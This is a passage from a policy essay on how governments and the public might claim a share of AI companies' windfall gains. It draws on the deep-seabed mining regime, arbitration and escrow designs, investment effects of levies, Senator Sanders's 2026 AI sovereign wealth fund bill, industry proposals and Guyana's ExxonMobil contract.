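| Reopening the terms | Three-quarters of members can impose changes after a review | Changes first need consensus in the Authority's council |

The agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the council if it joined, which would have let it block any change to the system. Russia abstained in the UN vote on the agreement because it thought the provisions on early investors favored the Americans. The Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the Senate never consented to it, and the United States is still not a member.

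The terms changed because seabed mining had turned out to be less profitable than people had hoped and many governments had come to prefer markets to central planning, not because of a discovery. The concessions brought in Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial countries. But before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially, developing countries had given up much of what they won in 1982, because the countries with the money and technology could stay out without losing much.

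The Authority's members still hadn't agreed on rules for commercial mining when its annual session in Jamaica ended, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, reported in *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) that the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts and that more than 40 governments opposed mining in international waters.

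Meanwhile, the United States is preparing to allow seabed mining under its own law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied for a US exploration license and a commercial recovery permit. The company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have sued over the government's handling of the exploration application.

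Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that countries outside the convention still have a duty under customary international law to prevent pollution from seabed mining. He separates this duty from the convention's bargain over who gets the minerals. If he is right, the United States would have to prevent this pollution even if it stayed out of the bargain. A country that refuses to join an AI agreement might similarly have to follow widely accepted safety rules without owing anyone a share of its profits.

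### Who could judge, and what would keep them independent

National courts are the obvious judges of a company's promise, because they can seize its assets. But the company's home government may depend on it for tax revenue or military technology, and could change the law to protect it. Foreign recipients may therefore prefer arbitrators. Most countries have joined a 1958 treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards, so a company with property around the world would find it hard to avoid paying.

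Arbitrators usually take office after a dispute begins, and by then the company may be the richest potential client for anyone qualified to serve. A standing panel would reduce this problem. Its members could serve single long terms that end in different years, and an outside body could fill vacancies. Construction projects use standing dispute boards, whose costs the parties share. For an AI agreement, the company could pay for several decades of the panel's work at signing, so that it couldn't later threaten to withhold funding. The agreement could also bar members from owning shares in AI companies or working for one soon after leaving the panel.

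Independence also requires some way to overturn a bad ruling. According to *Stable Agreements*, English courts will set aside an expert's decision for reasons such as fraud, partiality, a serious departure from the parties' instructions or a failure to give reasons. These grounds would suit an AI panel. Wider grounds for appeal would let courts correct more mistakes, but would give a rich company more chances to delay payment.

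The seabed regime has a standing court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Its 11 judges come from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, whose members are elected by governments for nine-year terms. Two mining contractors, NORI and TOML, have brought its first contested case, against the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first time judges have examined the legal limits of the Authority's discretion. The chamber can't replace the Authority's judgment with its own. An AI agreement could divide the work similarly, with one body setting the public's share and another checking that the first followed the rules. But the chamber has no power over the United States, which never accepted it.

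Forethought thinks an AI model could make a good arbitrator because it has no personal relationship with either side, and its biases might be easier to inspect than a human's. The parties would choose a developer they both trusted, agree on the exact question and test the model for fairness. Finding a neutral model is harder when one of the parties is an AI company, because the most capable model may be its own. A rival's model might not be neutral either, since the rival could gain if the company had to pay more. The parties could consult models from several developers and let human judges decide when the models' answers differ.

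Even a good ruling needs enforcement, because the company may otherwise ignore it. Forethought considers whether great powers could jointly build an enforcer strong enough to hold them to a deal, but notes that capturing such an enforcer "becomes the highest-stakes game in town". It hopes that AI systems designed by both sides could resist tampering, though nobody has built such a system.

A company could secure its promise less drastically by placing shares with an independent escrow agent at signing. The agent would release them only as the judge directed. If the invented company deposited 30% of its shares and issued no more, the deposited shares would be worth 3,000 after the surprise discovery, and the judge could award some or all of them without the company's cooperation. The company might still try to move its business elsewhere, so the agreement would need to protect the shares against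 that.

Escrow can also make leaving less attractive. In the example of companies A and B, A could earn 70 a year alone after its major discovery. If leaving meant losing shares that paid it 20 a year, A would be left with 50, and the even split could last. A would have to deposit those shares before the discovery, because afterward it would have no reason to.

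## How the prospect of repeated redistribution affects investment

An independent judge and shares held in escrow can make a company pay after a discovery. But if investors expect it to pay heavily after every discovery, they may not fund the research.

### One research project under different levies

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of leading to a discovery worth 2,000. It will probably fail, but its expected payoff is 200 (10% of 2,000), so a company that can afford to lose the 100 gains 100 on average by trying.

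Suppose the government takes half of the company's existing wealth, and everyone is certain that it will never do so again. The company is poorer, but the project still costs 100 and its expected payoff is still 200. As long as the company can fund the project, it should make the same choice as before.

Suppose investors expect the government to take half of each new discovery instead. A success then brings the company only 1,000, so the expected payoff falls to 100, which only covers the cost. Few investors would accept a 90% chance of losing everything for no gain on average. But if the public also pays half the cost, the company risks 50 for an expected payoff of 100, and the project becomes worthwhile again.

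| What investors expect | Cost to the company | Expected payoff | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Half of existing wealth, taken once | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Half of each new discovery | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Half of each new discovery, with the public paying half the cost | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The economist E. Cary Brown described a tax with this last property in 1948. Under it, companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once, and the government pays them if their deductions exceed their income. Most real taxes provide less relief for failed investments. A start-up that spends 100 and goes bankrupt usually has no profits to deduct the loss from, so its investors bear the whole cost.

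A much better project would still go ahead under a 50% levy. With a 20% chance of success, its expected payoff after the levy would be 200, twice the cost. A 20% levy would leave even the original project with an expected payoff of 160. Low rates and high thresholds therefore discourage much less investment, which fits the windfall function's purpose of keeping signatories competitive. Losing some of the research that a levy discourages may also do little harm, because laboratories in a race spend money partly to finish ahead of one another.

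An open re-trigger also leaves investors unsure what share of a discovery they would have to give up. If they fear that a judge could take 90%, they may abandon the project even if the judge would have taken only 20%. If the agreement caps the award at 30%, the expected payoff is at least 140, so the project is worth doing whatever the judge decides.

### Why a promise to take only once is hard to believe

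A one-time levy is harmless to investment only if people believe the government won't repeat it. But once the next discovery exists, taking half of it can't undo the research that led to it, so the government has the same reason to take half as it had the first time.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analyzed this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using patents as one example. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage research, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. A government that chose the best policy afresh every day would cancel patents as soon as they became valuable, and inventors who foresaw this would stop inventing.

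The prospect of redistribution can reduce investment even when the government is neither greedy nor short-sighted. In a 1980 model by the economist Stanley Fischer, people save in one period and the government needs revenue in the next. It can tax wages, which discourages work, or tax the savings, which already exist. A government that cares only about its citizens' welfare will tax the savings, even if it promised not to. People expect this and save less, so everyone is worse off than if the government could bind itself to its promise.

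A doubtful promise matters more for some projects than for others. If investors think there is a chance *q* that the government will take half the payoff from the next discovery, the hypothetical project has an expected payoff of 200 × (1 − *q*/2), which exceeds its cost of 100 unless they are certain of the levy. A weaker project with the same cost and an expected payoff of 150 before any levy is worthwhile only if *q* is below two-thirds.

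Recent history gives investors some reason to doubt that a temporary tax will end on schedule. In May 2022, after energy prices soared, Britain introduced an extra 25% tax on North Sea oil and gas profits and planned to end it by December 2025. By the end of 2024, governments of both main parties had extended the tax, and it was due to last until March 2030 at a rate of 38%.

*The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (Barry Eichengreen, 1989) examines capital levies, which are one-time taxes on wealth, usually to pay off government debt. Eichengreen argued that such a levy need not frighten savers if it follows an emergency that everyone can recognize and that the government didn't cause, such as a war. But most of the levies he studied failed. After the First World War, long political debates in Europe gave rich people time to avoid the tax or move their money abroad. The main exception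 he found was in American-occupied Japan after the Second World War, where opponents had little power to delay the levy.

Eichengreen's defense fits an AI discovery badly because investors wouldn't see the discovery as an accident. They paid for the research hoping for a discovery, and they expect more. A levy after mass unemployment looks more like a levy after a war. But if AI causes the unemployment, it will arrive just as the AI companies succeed, and investors will count the levy as a cost of success.

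### Senator Sanders's 50% levy

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would put half of every large AI company into a public fund. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. Its private owners would keep their shares but own only half the company.

The levy would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the training threshold each year so that a company couldn't escape the levy by finding a way to train an equally good model with less computing. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business.

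*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, calls the bill's transfer of shares a "one-time 50% tax". That is accurate for the shares a company already has, but the company would also have to give the fund one new share for every share it issued later, including shares for employees. The public's half would therefore not shrink when the company issued shares to raise money, whereas a stake from an ordinary one-off transfer would.

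Suppose a company worth 1,000 has already paid the levy, so its private owners' half is worth 500. If the company spends 100 of its own cash on the invented research project, the fund bears half the cost and receives half the payoff. The company is then worth 1,100 on average, and the private owners' half rises to 550.

If the company sells new shares to raise the 100, it is worth 1,200 on average, and the private owners together hold 600. The new investors need 100 of that to get their money back. This leaves the original owners with 500, the same as before, because the fund received free shares and paid for none of the research. The bill would therefore push companies to fund research with their own cash or loans, and to pay staff in cash rather than shares. Companies that depend on selling new shares, as OpenAI has, would find this hard.

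According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies that grow large enough later would also owe the levy, within 90 days of qualifying. The bill could therefore apply to a company that didn't exist when Congress passed it, which a windfall clause can't do.

Investors in a new company, however, would know from the start that they would lose half their stake if the company did well, while the public would share none of the losses of start-ups that failed before reaching the threshold. Their position is like that of investors who expect to lose half of each new discovery. The threshold might also lead some start-ups to turn customers away, because the owners of one with $199 million in AI receipts could lose half the company by earning another $2 million. They couldn't avoid the loss by splitting the business in two, because the bill would add up the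 receipts of companies under common control.

A company that had already given the fund half its shares would not owe another half after its next breakthrough. The government would also have less reason to demand more, because the fund would already own half of any gain. This makes the promise not to repeat the levy more believable than it would be after a levy in cash.

Sanders wants the fund to pay out 5% of its average market value each year. His office estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which would mean paying out $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that he expects the money to come from company dividends, so the fund would not have to sell shares. He acknowledged, though, that many AI firms aren't yet profitable.

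Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a blog post critical of the bill, objects that technology companies usually reinvest their profits instead of paying large dividends. Cameron also doubts that the shares would still be worth $7 trillion after the government took half of each company to slow its business. This doubt is a serious problem for the estimate because the fund's seven commissioners would vote its shares to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, and its representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit. Investors might then expect lower profits even if they were sure the government would never take another share.

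Critics told The Center Square that the levy would drive companies abroad. The bill has rules meant to prevent this. A foreign company that took over an American AI company would usually count as American if the American company's former shareholders held more than half of the foreign company's stock, unless it did substantial business in its new home country. The rules would not stop researchers from leaving to start a company abroad.

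The Senate bill has poor prospects. Its official record lists it as S. 4825, introduced on June 18, 2026. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) showed only one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Finance Committee the day it was introduced. Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

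### Other proposals of 2026

President Trump has talked about giving the public a stake soon, but hasn't published terms. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) recounts that in 2025 he ordered two departments to draft plans for a national wealth fund. His government has since taken holdings in Intel, US Steel and other companies. In June 2026 he spoke of AI companies "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026), and Tom's Hardware reported that his vice president, JD Vance, said he preferred "pre-distribution" to cash. By October Trump was less definite. When an interviewer asked about taking a share of the AI companies, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Cameron).

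A fixed stake would also gain value from later discoveries, but the companies may not offer one. Cameron cites a report that Altman privately rejected the plan to give the government 5% of OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) leaves most terms for later, and the company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The document, published in April, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but it leaves governments and AI companies to work out together how to pay for the fund. It also mentions higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, and possibly "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", but sets no rates. It is more specific about when safety nets would take effect. They would start automatically, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and the document ties them to current labor market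 data.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would wait for evidence before making the largest changes. He favors measures such as wage insurance and training grants to slow or reduce job losses. If AI greatly and permanently reduces the demand for labor, he thinks much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, but he doesn't say how high either should be.

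Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) sorts policies into three levels and uses the unemployment rate as its "primary trigger".

| US unemployment | Main support for workers | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more Americans, wage insurance, training grants | Accounts could receive shares in AI companies |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, triggered automatically | No new tax proposed |
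| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income | Possible taxes on AI use or capital gains, with no rates yet |

Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start before disruption is visible, because they need time to grow. According to the company's summary of its framework, such accounts can currently hold only index funds. The insurance would respond to events under a rule set beforehand, and the taxes would depend on negotiations held later, when the companies might be much stronger.

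An unemployment trigger has a clear advantage over one based on profits or perplexity, because AI companies don't produce the unemployment figures. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The US rate reached 10% in October 2009 after a financial crisis, when there was no AI windfall to share. AI might also cut people's pay without putting them out of work, which is why Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and labor's share of national income.

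*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* proposes a trigger for the tax as well as the benefits. Lawmakers would pass a tax on corporate equity now, but it would begin only if an index of job disruption showed a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. This would give companies more notice than a tax created during the crisis. Investors would also know that they would face the tax if AI replaced most workers, which may be when they hoped to make the most money.

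The plan builds on Altman's 2021 proposal that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. At that rate, private owners would still hold about 78% of a company after ten years, and the public would take about 27 years to acquire half. A repeated levy of this kind may harm investment less than a single larger one that people don't trust, because investors can work out its cost before they commit their money.

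Tax rates could also rise and fall under a rule. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, which announced $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation for work on the economic transition, Siddarth and Zaremba suggest studying tax rates or dividend formulas that respond to displacement, labor's share of income or extraordinary returns. They don't specify a formula.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value. This comes closest to the version of the invented project in which the public pays half the cost. Having to share the proceeds of a risky investment gives a company less reason to abandon it when the company has had public help. A company that gets no help would presumably owe the fund nothing, so the public might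 receive very little from a great discovery made with private money.

### Guyana's oil contract

Guyana has already faced the choice between keeping a contract and reopening it after a much larger discovery. In June 2016 its government signed a contract with a group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil. The companies had found oil off the coast the year before, but nobody yet knew how much there was.

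For every $100 of oil, the companies could keep up to $75 to recover their costs. They would split the rest equally with the government and pay it a 2% royalty. While costs took up the full $75, the government received $14.50, with $12.50 from the split and $2 from the royalty. If costs later fell to $20, it would receive $42. The government also agreed to pay the companies' income tax out of its own share.

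A stability clause barred Guyana's government from changing the contract or increasing the companies' financial burden without their consent. The government could still pass new taxes and other laws, but it had to compensate the companies if these reduced what they earned under the contract.

Three days after the signing, Exxon announced that the first field held between 800 million and 1.4 billion barrels. The companies later made more than 30 discoveries, and their estimate for the whole area rose to about 11 billion barrels. The contract covered all this oil, so the government's income rose with production and reached about $2.6 billion in 2024. The dispute is over the government's percentage share, which might have been reasonable for a risky first field but looked low for one of the largest oil finds of recent decades.

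The new discoveries also delayed the government's larger share. The contract let the companies deduct the cost of developing one field from the revenue of another, so each new project gave them more costs to recover before the government could get much more than $14.50. A standing formula can thus cover a surprise discovery and still postpone most of the payment, if the company can deduct the cost of the next discovery from the revenue of the first.

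Opposition politicians, lawyers and newspapers in Guyana called for the government to reopen the contract. The International Monetary Fund judged the contract's terms favorable to investors by international standards. The People's Progressive Party also criticized the contract while in opposition, but refused to reopen it after taking office in 2020. Its leaders said that Guyana had to respect the "sanctity of contract" and that a fight with the companies could slow investment and damage the country's reputation. The stability clause also meant that the companies would have to agree to new terms.

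Instead, the government wrote tougher terms for new contracts in other areas. Its 2023 model contract sets a 10% royalty, caps cost recovery at 65% and adds a 10% corporate tax. Before that tax, the government's minimum share is 27.5%, compared with 14.5% under the 2016 contract.

Keeping the signed contract and setting better terms in later ones was a reasonable way to learn from a bad deal without breaking a promise, though nobody can tell whether reopening the contract would have driven investors away. The same approach would work less well for AI. An oil company needs a new contract to drill in another area, which gives the government another chance to set terms. An AI company doesn't need the public's permission to make its next discovery, so under a fixed agreement it could keep the old terms for every later discovery.

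### When bargaining power shifts

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why governments often reopen such contracts. Before a company invests, the host country needs its money and skills, and nobody knows whether the mine or oil field will make a profit. The company can ask for generous terms because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has built the mine, it can't move it. The risk has passed, so the terms look too generous, and the government can demand more. Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain". Chile, for example, bought majority stakes in its large American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalized them in 1971.

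Guyana gained some of this bargaining power but has been slow to use it. The oil companies had put billions of dollars into equipment that was useful only there, but Guyana still wanted them to invest billions more in later fields. It also wanted American support against Venezuela, which claims about two-thirds of Guyana's territory. This may have made the government reluctant to quarrel with an American company. Vernon's argument applies best when a company has finished investing and the host needs nothing more from it.

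AI companies are far from that point. According to Byrne, America's largest data-center companies are marshalling more than £1 trillion in new investment. If a government took too much from one generation of data centers, the companies could build the next elsewhere.

AI companies can also move more of what they already own. A data center's buildings and power lines have to stay where they are, but the company can ship the chips abroad or stop replacing them as they become obsolete. The model is a set of files that the company can quickly copy to another country. If a small country hosted a data center and then demanded half of the profits from the AI running there, the company could serve the same customers from a data center elsewhere and leave the host with a building full of aging chips.

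A country with scarce electricity may have the most bargaining power before it connects a company to the grid. Byrne notes that another 315 data-center projects in Britain had applied for grid connections by July 2026, and that Microsoft and other firms had been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might promise a large share of its gains in return for an earlier date. Once connected, it would have much less reason to agree to new payments, so Britain would do better to settle its share before it provides the power.

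The United States has a stronger hold on its AI companies. Most of their senior staff and many of their shareholders live there, and the government can restrict exports of chips and technology. These are much harder to move than a model, so Vernon's argument applies better to the United States than to a country that only hosts data centers. The hold would weaken if enough researchers left, or if the next major discovery came from a company that had never been American.

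Countries with many customers can also tax AI companies that leave but want to keep selling there. Suppose a company moves its headquarters and models from California to Singapore but still receives $100 billion a year in revenue from American customers. A 5% tax on those sales would collect $5 billion a year, and the company could avoid it only by giving up the customers. However, a tax on sales would also fall on companies that had no profit to share.
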